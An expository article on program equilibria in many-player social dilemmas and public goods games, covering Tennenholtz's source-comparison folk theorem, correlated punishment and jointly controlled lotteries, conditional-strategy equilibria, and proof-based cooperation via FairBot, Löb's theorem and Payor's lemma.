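# Program equilibria in many-player public goods games and social dilemmas

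## Many-player social dilemmas and games played by programs

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by not cooperating, but the group as a whole gains if everyone cooperates. Examples include paying for clean air and limiting fishing in a shared lake. Game theory predicts less cooperation in these situations than would be best for the group. That prediction can change if the players let computer programs decide for them and each program can read the others' code before acting. Theorists have discussed such games since the 1980s, but often only for two players, and larger groups raise difficulties that don't arise with two.

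The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S, with T > R > P > S. Defection is a dominant action because it gives a higher payoff against both a cooperator (T > R) and a defector (P > S). Both players therefore defect and receive P, although both would prefer R. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone.

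### Dilemmas for groups

Researchers have never fully agreed on how to extend this to n players. *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) proposes a definition that covers most of the usual cases. When k of the other players cooperate, a player gets C(k) by cooperating and D(k) by defecting. An action counts as cooperation if everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, so that C(n − 1) > D(0), and if one player's switch to it never lowers another player's payoff and sometimes raises it. Peña and Nöldeke call the game an n-player prisoner's dilemma if defecting is also at least as good as cooperating for every k, and better for some k.

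One such game, the linear public goods game, has become a favourite for experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each of n players holds 1 unit and either keeps it or contributes it. An organiser multiplies the pot by m and splits it equally among all n players. A player who contributes alongside k others gets m(k + 1)/n, while a player who keeps the unit when k others contribute gets 1 + mk/n. Keeping the unit therefore yields 1 − m/n more, whatever k is. The game is a dilemma when m lies between 1 and n, because everyone prefers full contribution to none, but each player gets more by keeping the unit than by contributing it.

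Take three players and a multiplier of 2. Each unit in the pot becomes 2, of which every player receives 2/3.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each other player gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | – | 6 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 4 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

A player who switches from keeping to contributing loses 1/3 and gives each of the other two players 2/3. The group gains 1 in total from each switch, but no self-interested player has a reason to make it.

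*The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (2024) distinguishes public goods games, in which people contribute to produce something, from commons games, in which the resource already exists and cooperation can consist in restraint. The best-known example of a commons is the pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the tragedy of the commons. Suppose one more cow brings its owner b but leaves poorer grass, a total loss of c shared equally among the n herdsmen. The owner adds the cow if b exceeds c/n, and the group is worse off if b is less than c. If b and c are constant, this is a public goods game with restraint in place of contribution. Real pastures are less regular, because a few cows do almost no damage and a ruined pasture cannot get much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws two consequences. The herdsmen's total payoff can peak well before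 everyone abstains, since an unused pasture benefits nobody, and the temptation to graze grows as more of the others hold back.

Some public goods, such as a bridge or an election victory, are provided either in full or not at all. Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* analysed a threshold game for such goods, in which each person may make a fixed contribution and the good is provided only if enough people do. In one variant, contributors get their money back if too few contribute. Suppose three players hold 1 unit each, and a good worth 2 to everyone is provided if at least two contribute. With exactly two contributors, each contributor ends with 2 and the third player with 3. A contributor who withdrew would prevent the good from being provided and end with 1, while the third player would end with 2 instead of 3 by joining in. The efficient number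 of contributors is therefore an equilibrium, as Palfrey and Rosenthal found for such games generally. Without refunds, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a lone contributor ends with nothing. Defection is no longer dominant, and a player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

### How group size affects people

Larger groups might cooperate less because people trust a crowd less than a partner, or because the temptation to defect grows with the group. In the public goods game with a constant m, for example, a player's return on each unit they contribute, m/n, shrinks as n rises. To separate these explanations, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, held constant across group sizes what a player earns when all cooperate, when all defect, when that player alone defects and when that player alone cooperates.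 Their participants played 21 repeated games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Each game lasted a minute on average, and players could change their action at any moment.

When the only choices were to cooperate or defect, mean cooperation was 57.2% in pairs and 13.2% in groups of nine. In a regression, Martínez-Martínez and Normann estimated that each extra player lowered cooperation by about 4.7 percentage points. Groups of two and three often reached full cooperation, but groups of four or more hardly ever did.

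Their explanation is that members are uncertain about what the others will do. A strategy of cooperating until somebody defects is beneficial in the long run only if every other member cooperates from the start. If each of the others independently does so with probability 0.9, the chance that they all do is 0.9 for a pair and about 0.43 for a group of nine. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Control in Multiplayer Social Dilemmas*, attribute the difficulty of cooperation in large groups to the small influence of any one member. The participants in the experiment could see what share of their group was cooperating but not who had defected, so they could not have singled out defectors for punishment even if the rules had allowed it.

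The size effect was not significant under the payoffs that rewarded a lone defector most, where cooperation was already low. Earlier public goods experiments, mostly with a known last round, gave mixed results on group size, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite one with groups of 10, 40 and 100 in which larger groups contributed more. Their own two-action data come from three laboratory sessions of about two dozen people each.

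### Letting programs play

A natural way to try to resolve a social dilemma is a conditional promise, such as "I will contribute if you do", but a promise stated only in words may not determine what the players do. If two players each promise to copy the other, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to copy and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz gave such promises an exact meaning by writing them as computer programs.

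A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the three-player public goods game. Each player submits a program in place of an action. The program receives the code of all the other programs and outputs its player's action, and those actions determine the payoffs as in the original game. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no single player gains by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states these definitions for any number of players. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restricts its definitions to two players for simplicity.

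Every program must also finish and output something. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a programming language without loops. Another convention is to count a program that never stops as defecting.

The equilibria of the original game remain equilibria when players submit programs. For example, if all three players submit a program that ignores its input and always keeps the unit, none of them gains by switching to another program. Letting programs read each other's code adds further equilibria, the simplest of which appears with two players. Suppose two people play the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. Each gets 1.5 if both contribute and 1 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 0.75 and the other gets 1.75, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose both submit a clique program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects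 otherwise.

If both players submit the clique program, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 1.5. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ, the remaining clique program defects, and the deviator gets 1 at best. Neither player gains by deviating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a game played only once.

A clique program has to refer to its own text. Tennenholtz relies on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a list of instructions and a file, which other programs or the program itself can read. The rules of the game can provide each program with a copy of its own code. If they don't, the programmer can write a quine, a program that reconstructs its own text, typically by storing a template of that text and filling a gap in the template with the template itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*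 (2022) treats the choice between the two as a matter of convenience, since the same results follow. The self-reference doesn't cause an infinite regress, because a program can compare two texts character by character without running them.

The drawback of the clique program is that its test is very strict. It treats a program with one extra space as an outsider, even if that program would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues point out that if two people each write a slightly different version of the clique program, their programs will defect on each other.

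Two terms mark out what programs could hope to sustain. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some choice of strategies, possibly random ones, produces it. It matters whether the players can coordinate their randomness. In the threshold game above, a shared random draw that picks which player sits out gives everyone 7/3 on average, and no independent choices can do that. Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets at least the minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In symbols, player i's minimax value is

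min over the others' strategies of (max over i's actions of i's payoff).

Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games states that programs can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs, whatever the number of players. In the three-player public goods game, payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least 1, because a player who keeps the unit has 1 even if the other two contribute nothing. Full contribution meets this condition, since each player gets 2. So does the outcome with two contributors and one free rider, since the contributors get 4/3. The outcome with a single contributor does not, because that player gets only 2/3.

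### What a third player changes

In a two-player game, refusing to contribute punishes only the player who defected, but in a larger group it also punishes players who contributed. Suppose players 1 and 2 contribute while player 3 keeps its unit, which gives them payoffs of 4/3, 4/3 and 7/3. If player 1's program responds by withholding too, player 3's payoff falls to 5/3, but player 2's falls to 2/3 even though player 2 contributed.

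One punisher is enough in this case, because player 3 gets 5/3 instead of the 2 it would get from full contribution. Larger groups need more punishers. With nine players and the same multiplier of 2, a lone defector gains unless at least four of the other eight also withhold their contributions, so several programs have to react to the same defection.

Cooper and colleagues construct a three-player game in which player 1 can choose whom to punish, so it matters a great deal who defected. Everyone gets 6 if all cooperate. If player 2 alone defects, player 2 gets 11 and the others get 3 each. Player 1 can fine player 2 by 3 and give the money to player 3, or do the reverse. The fine alone leaves player 2 with 8, which is still more than 6. Player 2 drops to 5 only if player 3 also stops cooperating. If player 1 fines player 3 by mistake, player 2 ends with 14 and player 3 with nothing. Programs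 that compare texts can identify the player whose text differs. Identifying the defector is harder for programs that use only behaviour, because player 2 may be defecting to punish a defection by player 3.

Program equilibrium rules out profitable deviations only by single players, but in a game with many players, several may gain by deviating together. If nobody contributes in the public goods game, a player who starts contributing alone lowers their own payoff from 1 to 2/3, but if two players start together, each one's payoff rises to 4/3.

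Programs written by different people must also be able to cooperate in one group. Suppose two players submit identical clique programs, each of which contributes only if both other programs are exact copies of it. The third player's program contributes whenever the others do, but its text is different, so neither clique program contributes. The third program then doesn't contribute either, and all three players end with 1. The two players with matching programs would have ended with 4/3 each if only they had contributed, and with 2 each if all three players had.

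## Comparing source code: the folk theorem for any number of players

The two-player clique program needs only one response to a mismatch, because there is only one other player to punish. In a larger group, the program must also determine whom to punish and how each of the other players responds. Tennenholtz uses a table that lists a response to every possible deviator, and all players submit the same program text, including the table.

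### The program

For a game with n players, the program runs as follows.

```
1. For every pair of different players i and j:
      X(i, j) := what j does to punish i
2. For every player i:
      X(i, i) := what i does if nobody deviates
3. For every player k other than MY INDEX, in order:
      if P(k) ≠ MY PROGRAM, play X(k, MY INDEX) and stop
4. Play X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX)
```

Line 1 stores the punishments. For each player i, the programmer finds and enters strategies with which the other players hold player i to the minimax value. Line 2 stores the outcome the group wants. The two lines fill a table of n² entries, each a fixed strategy that may be random, such as contributing with probability 1/2.

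Line 3 compares P(k), the text of player k's program, with MY PROGRAM, the text of the program doing the comparing. MY INDEX is the number of the player who submitted that program. It lets identical texts produce different actions, since player 2's copy looks up column 2 of the table and player 5's copy looks up column 5. If player k's text differs from MY PROGRAM, the program plays its part in punishing player k and stops. If two players' texts differ from MY PROGRAM, all the remaining copies punish the player with the lower number. The program reaches line 4 and plays its part of the agreed outcome only if every text matches. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so he writes out each assignment and comparison separately.

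In the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, the others punish a player by keeping their units. The program that sustains full contribution has "contribute" for the three entries in line 2 and "keep" for the six in line 1. If all three players submit this text, they all contribute and get 2 each. If player 3 submits something else, player 1's copy finds that player 2's text matches and player 3's doesn't, so it looks up X(3, 1) and keeps its unit. Player 2's copy also keeps its unit. Player 3 can then get 1 by keeping or 2/3 by contributing, both less than 2.

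Changing X(3, 3) to "keep" produces a different equilibrium, in which players 1 and 2 contribute and player 3 free-rides. The payoffs are 4/3, 4/3 and 7/3, and any player who submits another program gets at most 1. Player 3 has to submit the common text too. A one-line program that always keeps the unit would take the action the table lists for player 3, but because its text would differ, the others would keep their units as well, and player 3 would get 1 instead of 7/3.

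### Proof of the theorem

Tennenholtz's theorem states that a combination of payoffs occurs in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by randomising independently and every player gets at least their minimax value.

One direction of the theorem follows from the program above. Suppose line 2 contains strategies that give every player at least their minimax value. If all players submit the program, they play these strategies. If player i alone submits a different text, the other players' programs detect the difference and carry out the punishment, which limits player i to the minimax value whatever the new program does. Player i was already getting at least that much, so player i gains nothing by deviating.

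Folk theorems for repeated games also rely on punishment, but the players must still choose to carry it out after someone deviates, which may leave them worse off. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, call this the problem of empty threats. It doesn't arise in a program game because players can't change their programs after submitting them.

For the other direction, consider any programs that form an equilibrium. Each program outputs one strategy, and the computer carries out the random choices separately, so the payoffs come from independent strategies. Each player must also get at least the minimax value. Tennenholtz's written proof doesn't spell this step out, but it follows from the rules of his programming language, in which programs can test whether two texts are identical but can't analyse what a text would do. The other players' programs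 must therefore react in the same way to every text from player i that matches none of theirs. Player i can work out this reaction, find the best action against it, and write a program that plays this action, adding a useless line if needed to make the text new. By definition, a best response earns at least the minimax value. If player i had been getting less, switching to this program would have been profitable, so the original programs wouldn't have been an equilibrium.

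### Why punishers need to correlate

With three or more players, several players do the punishing, rather than just one as in the two-player case, and how well they punish can depend on whether they can coordinate their random choices. This problem doesn't arise in the public goods game, because punishers there only have to keep their units, which involves no randomness.

In a different game, two punishers each choose H or T and a target chooses A or B. The target gets the following payoffs.

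| Punishers' choices | Target plays A | Target plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Both H | 0 | 1 |
| Both T | 1 | 0 |
| One H, one T | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the punishers choose independently, playing H with probabilities p and q. The target gets 1 − pq on average from A and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) from B. To hurt the target, the punishers need both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to be large. But the product of these two numbers is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so they can't both exceed 1/4. Whatever p and q are, A or B therefore gives the target at least 3/4 on average. The punishers can hold the target to exactly 3/4 by each tossing a fair coin. Half the time their coins disagree, and then the target gets 1 whatever it does.

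If the punishers can share one coin, they can avoid disagreeing by both playing H on heads and both playing T on tails. The target then gets 1/2 from either action. The punishers can't push the target below 1/2, because A and B never both give it 0, so a target that picks A or B with equal probability gets at least 1/2 whatever they do.

The difference affects which agreements are stable. Suppose an agreement gives the target 0.6. If the punishers randomise independently, the target can submit another program and get 3/4, so the agreement fails. If they share a coin, the target gets only 1/2 by deviating and will keep to the agreement. This game is a form of three-person Matching Pennies. The paper *limits of correlation* presents it with payoffs of −1 and 0, where independent punishers hold the target to −1/4. Adding 1 to every payoff gives the 3/4 used here.

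The figure of 3/4 also depends on programs being limited to comparing texts. In a richer language, the punishers' programs could read the probability with which the target's program plays A, and both play H if it is at least 1/2 and T otherwise. A target that plays a fixed mixture of A and B would then get at most 1/2, even though the punishers share no coin.

Correlated punishments are also easier to compute, which matters because someone has to work out the entries in line 1 before the players submit their programs. Halpern and colleagues note that linear programming can find a correlated punishment. The unknowns are the probabilities of the punishers' joint actions (HH, HT, TH and TT in the example), and the target's payoff from each of its own actions is a weighted sum of these probabilities. If the punishers act independently, the payoffs contain products of unknowns, such as pq above,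 so the problem is no longer linear.

### Lotteries that no player can rig

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, showed how two players can run a lottery together, such as a shared coin toss, without trusting each other or a third party. Instead of programs, the players use commitment devices, which are abstract rules that choose their owner's action based on which device the other player has chosen.

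In this construction, a device consists of a plan that gives a probability to each combination of actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the two players' plans match, the devices add their numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remaining fraction to draw a combination of actions from the plan. Otherwise, each device plays its fall-back action.

Suppose two players can each fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if neither does. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. Under a fair plan, player 1 fights alone if the fractional part of the sum of their submitted numbers is below 0.5, and player 2 fights alone otherwise. If player 1 submits 0.7 and player 2 submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3, so player 1 fights alone.

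Neither player can rig this lottery. If player 2 picks a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the fraction is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever player 1 submits. The same holds with the roles reversed. This procedure is called a jointly controlled lottery.

Each player gets 5 on average under the fair plan. Tennenholtz's programs can't achieve this, because they randomise separately. If each player gives way with probability q, each gets 2 + 6q − 8q² on average, which is at most 3⅛ (when q = 3/8). Kalai and colleagues give the same maximum for a more complicated version of this game. If one player submits a different plan, the other falls back to fighting in this game, and the player who deviated gets at most 2.

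By their commitment folk theorem, players with such devices can sustain every individually rational combination of payoffs in any finite two-player game, including those that require correlated actions. A single collection of devices is enough for all the equilibria of a given game, and it includes devices for players who prefer to choose an action without committing.

The lottery extends to larger groups. In the threshold game with three players, where two contributions are enough to provide the good, each player can submit a number, and the fractional part of the sum determines who sits out. Player 1 sits out if it is below 1/3, player 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and player 3 otherwise. No player can improve their own chances of sitting out by choosing a different number.

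Kalai and colleagues prove their theorem only for two players. In a short remark, they state that the same technique works for n players and yields every feasible payoff that is individually rational when the punishers may correlate, because the punishers can jointly control which punishment they use. In the game with H and T, if the target's plan differed from theirs, the two punishers would add their numbers and both play H if the fractional part of the sum was below 0.5, and both play T otherwise. The target could then be sure of only 1/2, so more agreements would be stable than in Tennenholtz's theorem.

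This works only if the target can't see the numbers. A target that knew both could work out whether the punishers were about to play H or T, choose the action that gives it a payoff of 1, and escape the punishment. Kalai and colleagues face a similar problem with two players. A player may need to pick the fall-back action at random before submitting a device, and an opponent whose device could react to that pick might escape the punishment. Their collection of devices therefore contains none that react to the other player's fall-back action. Such secrecy is hard to arrange in a program game because programs read each other's code, so the target can see any number that the other punishers can see. Tennenholtz's programs keep their random choices hidden by making them only after the comparisons, but then the punishers can't see each other's choices either.

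Kalai and colleagues suggest using cryptography to let players submit a choice publicly but keep it secret until later. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract depends on whether the two players chose the same number of primes. As long as factoring large numbers is hard, nobody else can tell how many primes a player used. The players can prove their choices later by revealing the primes.

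In repeated games, the punishers can even agree on a secret after the deviation. In the equilibrium that Halpern and colleagues construct, the players follow a fixed sequence of actions until someone deviates. The others then use their moves to exchange encrypted messages and agree on a secret random seed, which they use to correlate their punishments for the rest of the game. A one-shot program game has no later rounds, so the punishers would need to share a secret from the start.

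Secrecy matters less when the lottery only chooses among agreed outcomes. In *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018), two players of a many-player game run lotteries through their own moves, and the whole group acts on the results. These lotteries replace an outside device for coordinating the players.

### Conditioning on actions instead of code

Programs and commitment devices both respond to what the other players submit, not to the resulting actions. Kalai and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. If each shop's rule responded to the text of the other's advertisement, both prices would be well defined.

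Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, also use promises about actions, but add a rule for cases where the promises don't fit together. Each player submits a function that names an action for every combination of the others' actions. An outcome is consistent if every player's function names the action that the player takes in it. If exactly one outcome is consistent, the players carry it out. If several are, they carry out the one that is at least as good for everyone as all the others. If no outcome qualifies, the players disagree and everyone gets the worst payoff in the game.

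If both players in the prisoner's dilemma promise to copy each other, this rule selects mutual cooperation over mutual defection, because both prefer it. A player who switched to unconditional defection would get mutual defection instead.

The outcomes that such promises can support depend on the number of players. For two players, Bastianello and Ismail prove a folk theorem that covers every combination of definite actions in which each player gets at least their maximin payoff, the most a player can guarantee with a fixed action when the other responds as harmfully as possible. This can be lower than the minimax value, because the punisher can tailor the response to that action. For three players, they prove that there is always at least one equilibrium outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Their construction picks an outcome that gives one player their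 highest payoff in the game. In the three-player public goods game, that player free-rides on the other two. Full contribution is also an equilibrium there, for example if each player promises to contribute only if both others do.

With four or more players, every combination of actions is an equilibrium outcome. Bastianello and Ismail only sketch the argument, which is to choose the promises so that no single player can create a new consistent outcome. Anyone who deviates then causes a disagreement and gets the worst payoff.

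For games with two actions, counting shows why this takes four players. A player's promise rejects an outcome if it names a different action from the one the player takes there. Each outcome other than the agreed one must be rejected by at least two players' promises, because a single player could withdraw their own rejection and make the outcome consistent if it were the only one. With n players there are 2ⁿ outcomes, so at least 2 × (2ⁿ − 1) rejections are needed. For any given actions by the others, a player's promise names one of the player's two actions, so it rejects exactly half of the outcomes. This gives n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ rejections in all. Three players have 12 rejections but need 14. Four players have 32 and need only 30, and these can be distributed in the required way.

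This result permits outcomes that programs could never sustain. In a four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a lone contributor gets only 1/2. With programs, that player could submit "always keep" and be sure of at least 1. If players make promises about actions instead, announcing "I will keep my unit whatever you do" may lead only to a disagreement. The player then gets 1/2, because the model assumes that contradictory promises lead to the worst payoff. An outside authority would have to enforce this, since people in a real public goods game whose promises conflict would still have their units and could keep them.

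### Agreeing on a single text

Tennenholtz's program avoids contradictions by comparing texts, but all n players must then submit exactly the same text. Agreeing on the outcome isn't enough, because the table also lists what each player does after each possible deviation. In the nine-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, four punishers are enough to deter a lone defector, so there are many ways to choose them. If two players both want full contribution but name different punishers, their texts will differ and their programs will punish each other. Even rounding can cause a mismatch, since a computer can store most probabilities only approximately. Programs that compare behaviour instead of text can tolerate such differences. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that simulate one another, if the programs share random numbers.

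The players also have to choose among very many equilibria. Suppose the players in the three-player public goods game contribute with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Player i then gets 1 − pᵢ + (2/3)(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) on average, which is at least 1 whenever pᵢ is at most twice the sum of the other two probabilities. Every combination that meets this condition for all three players is a program equilibrium.

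Some of these equilibria are nearly as bad as having no agreement. If all three players submit a program under which each contributes with probability 1/10, they get 1.1 each. If one player alone switches to the program for full contribution, its text no longer matches the others', so the other two keep their units and that player gets at most 1. The rule that deters free riding therefore also deters a player from switching alone to a program for a better agreement.

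The players may also disagree about which equilibrium is best, since each would rather be the free rider who gets 7/3 than get 2 with everyone contributing. If each submits a version of the program in which they sit out, no two texts match, so all three keep their unit and get 1. Choosing a text at random works poorly, especially in large groups. With just two texts to choose from, three players all match with probability 1/4, and nine players with probability 1/256.

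The folk theorem doesn't explain how a group would choose one text. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in an office that stocks a great many contracts, where the sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think it is hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without communication, but fairly likely if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish the question of which equilibrium is chosen from the question of which equilibria exist. They study the choice for two players using replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that earn more than the population average become more common. They find that these dynamics can lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

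## Groups that cooperate by proving things about one another

Programs with different source code can still cooperate if each can work out what the others will do. Each could run the others, but if they all do this, the simulations may never end. Critch (2023), in *Acausal Normalcy*, notes that nested arguments avoid this problem. A program can prove something about another program's output without running it, even if that output depends on what the other program can prove. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed this proof-based approach for two players, and their central argument carries over to larger groups almost unchanged.

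### Provability and Löb's theorem

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Any text can be coded as a number, so PA can express claims about programs and proofs. Let ⊢ x mean that PA proves x. Let □x, read "x is provable", be the statement within PA that PA proves x. Because □x is an ordinary statement, it can appear inside other proofs. Two rules govern □.

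- **Necessitation:** if ⊢ x, then ⊢ □x. If a proof of x exists, PA can verify that proof step by step.
- **Distributivity:** ⊢ □(x → y) → (□x → □y). A proof that x implies y, joined to a proof of x, makes a proof of y.

By Löb's theorem, if ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x. PA proves "if x is provable, then x is true" only for statements x that it also proves. If PA proved this for 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore can't prove □x → x for every statement x, and it can't prove its own consistency.

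The proof of Löb's theorem starts from a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then x". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then x" is also provable. "L is provable" is provable too, by a third rule, ⊢ □L → □□L. Together these give a proof of x, and the theorem assumes that if x is provable, then x is true. So if L is provable, then x. This statement is equivalent to L, so PA has proved L. Therefore L is provable, and x is true.

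### The group FairBot

The FairBot of Barasz and colleagues cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other player cooperates. In a group, a FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that all the other members do. Suppose three players submit FairBots in the public goods game, and let A, B and C be the statements that players 1, 2 and 3 contribute. The programs then satisfy these conditions:

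- A ↔ □(B ∧ C)
- B ↔ □(A ∧ C)
- C ↔ □(A ∧ B)

Löb's theorem shows that everyone contributes, although at first sight the conditions also fit everyone refusing. Let E stand for A ∧ B ∧ C, the statement that all three contribute.

1. ⊢ □E → □(B ∧ C), and likewise for the other two pairs, because a proof that all three contribute also establishes that any two of them do.
2. ⊢ □E → A, ⊢ □E → B and ⊢ □E → C, from line 1 and the programs' conditions.
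3. ⊢ □E → E, by combining the three parts of line 2.
4. ⊢ E, by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues give this argument for two players and credit Vladimir Slepnev with first showing that FairBot cooperates with itself. The same steps work for any number of players.

The result depends on programs needing a proof to contribute. Suppose the three programs instead contribute unless PA proves that at least one of the others keeps its unit. A proof that all three keep their units would then make each of them do so, and by Löb's theorem they all do. Each program ends with 1, compared with 2 for each FairBot, even though this rule seems more generous.

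FairBots don't have to be identical to cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that two of them can use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms include a common system strong enough for the argument. FairBots therefore avoid the main weakness of the clique program, which defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

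Suppose player 3 submits a program that always keeps its unit. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it doesn't prove that player 3 contributes. Neither of the other two programs finds the proof it needs, so both keep their units and everyone gets 1. Nobody can exploit a FairBot, because it contributes only when PA proves that all the others contribute, and if PA is sound, they do. A player whose program keeps the unit therefore gets 1 instead of 2, so full contribution is a program equilibrium.

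PA can't prove that a FairBot defects next to an unconditional defector. It proves only that PA would be inconsistent if the FairBot contributed. The defection follows if we assume that PA is consistent, so Barasz and colleagues use a stronger system, PA+1, which adds that assumption as an axiom.

A FairBot contributes only if it can prove that all the others will, so in a large group one unconditional defector can prevent a contribution that would have benefited everyone. With nine players and a multiplier of 2, eight contributors would get 16/9 each even if the ninth player kept its unit, but eight FairBots facing one unconditional defector get only 1 each. Programs that require a proof about only some of the others can avoid this loss. FairBots also contribute alongside unconditional contributors when they could exploit them, and Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do so.

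### Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, gives a different test for groups. Each program contributes if it can prove the statement "if the group proves that everyone contributes, then everyone contributes". The programs can use different proof systems, provided that each one extends PA. Write □₁, □₂ and □₃ for provability in the three systems, and let □x now mean that all three systems prove x. Critch's theorem assumes the following:

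- ⊢ □₁(□E → E) → A
- ⊢ □₂(□E → E) → B
- ⊢ □₃(□E → E) → C

If all three systems prove □E → E, then all three programs contribute, so ⊢ □(□E → E) → E. The theorem then follows from a lemma by James Payor, which has a six-line proof: if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from any assumption.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
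3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, which is the lemma's assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 5 and 3.

With E in place of x, the last line is the statement that everyone contributes. Each program has to prove line 4 before it contributes, so the argument supplies the proof that the programs are searching for.

Critch's three assumptions don't specify what a program does if it finds no proof. To be safe from exploitation, it must then keep its unit. Suppose the programs follow this rule and all use PA, but one player always keeps. By Löb's theorem, a proof of □E → E would yield a proof of E, which is false. If PA is sound, there is therefore no proof of □E → E, so everyone keeps their units.

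Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the proof using Payor's lemma and about 18 for the proof using Löb's theorem, including the proof of Löb's theorem itself. If the theorem is taken as given, the FairBot proof takes only four lines. But Payor's lemma also needs fewer assumptions, because it uses neither the self-referential sentence L nor the rule □x → □□x.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026) compares the two routes using possible worlds. Each world's arrows point to the worlds "visible" from it, and □x is true in a world if x is true in every world visible from it. To prove that everyone contributes, one assumes that someone doesn't and looks for a contradiction.

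With Critch's test, suppose E is false in some world u. Then □E → E isn't provable in u, so there is a visible world v in which □E is true but E is false. Since E is false in v, the same reasoning gives a world w, visible from v, in which E is false. But □E is true in v, so E must be true in w, which is a contradiction.

This argument goes two worlds deep, while the Löbian version in the March 2026 post needs four. The post also argues that two is the natural depth, because it matches a person who imagines an opponent imagining them and then stops.

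### Different tests, same program

The March 2026 post treated the two-player version of Payor's test as a new kind of FairBot. The program cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate if its own cooperation is provable, or A ↔ □(□A → B). The same author corrected this in July 2026 in *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) explains that this condition is equivalent in provability logic to the original FairBot's, and to a third definition that Slepnev had proposed.

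The equivalence also holds in groups. Suppose player 1's program satisfies A ↔ □(□A → B ∧ C).

- If □(B ∧ C) is true, then □(□A → B ∧ C) is true as well, because a provable statement provably follows from anything. So A is true.
- If A is true, then □(□A → B ∧ C) is true. By the rule □x → □□x, PA also proves that this test succeeds, so □A is true, and by the same rule so is □□A. Distributivity then gives □(B ∧ C).

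So A ↔ □(B ∧ C), which is the condition for the group FairBot. If all the programs use PA and contribute only when they find the proof, Critch's test reduces to the same condition, though proving this requires Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma therefore gives a shorter explanation of why FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't enlarge the set of groups that can cooperate when proofs have unlimited length.

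A program can cooperate with its own copy and be unexploitable without being equivalent to FairBot. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes one that cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that the other program cooperates.

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) proposes another arrangement, in which the members of a group agree on a shared process X and contribute if X provably activates. X activates if and only if it can be proved that everyone would contribute if X provably activated. This follows from the members' own rules, so X activates and everyone contributes. The logic is simpler because only X has to check the whole group, but Payor warns that members could manipulate X if its checks are unreliable.

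Payor had hoped to get beyond Löb's theorem but concluded that the core mechanism "really does echo" it. In a later note, Payor wrote that the new constructions still seemed to have better foundations, but that it was still unclear why.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) compares the two results in everyday terms, calling □x "belief" in x, □x → x "reliability" and □(□x → x) "trust". Trust implies belief by Löb's theorem, and by Payor's lemma, belief in x follows if trust provably implies x.

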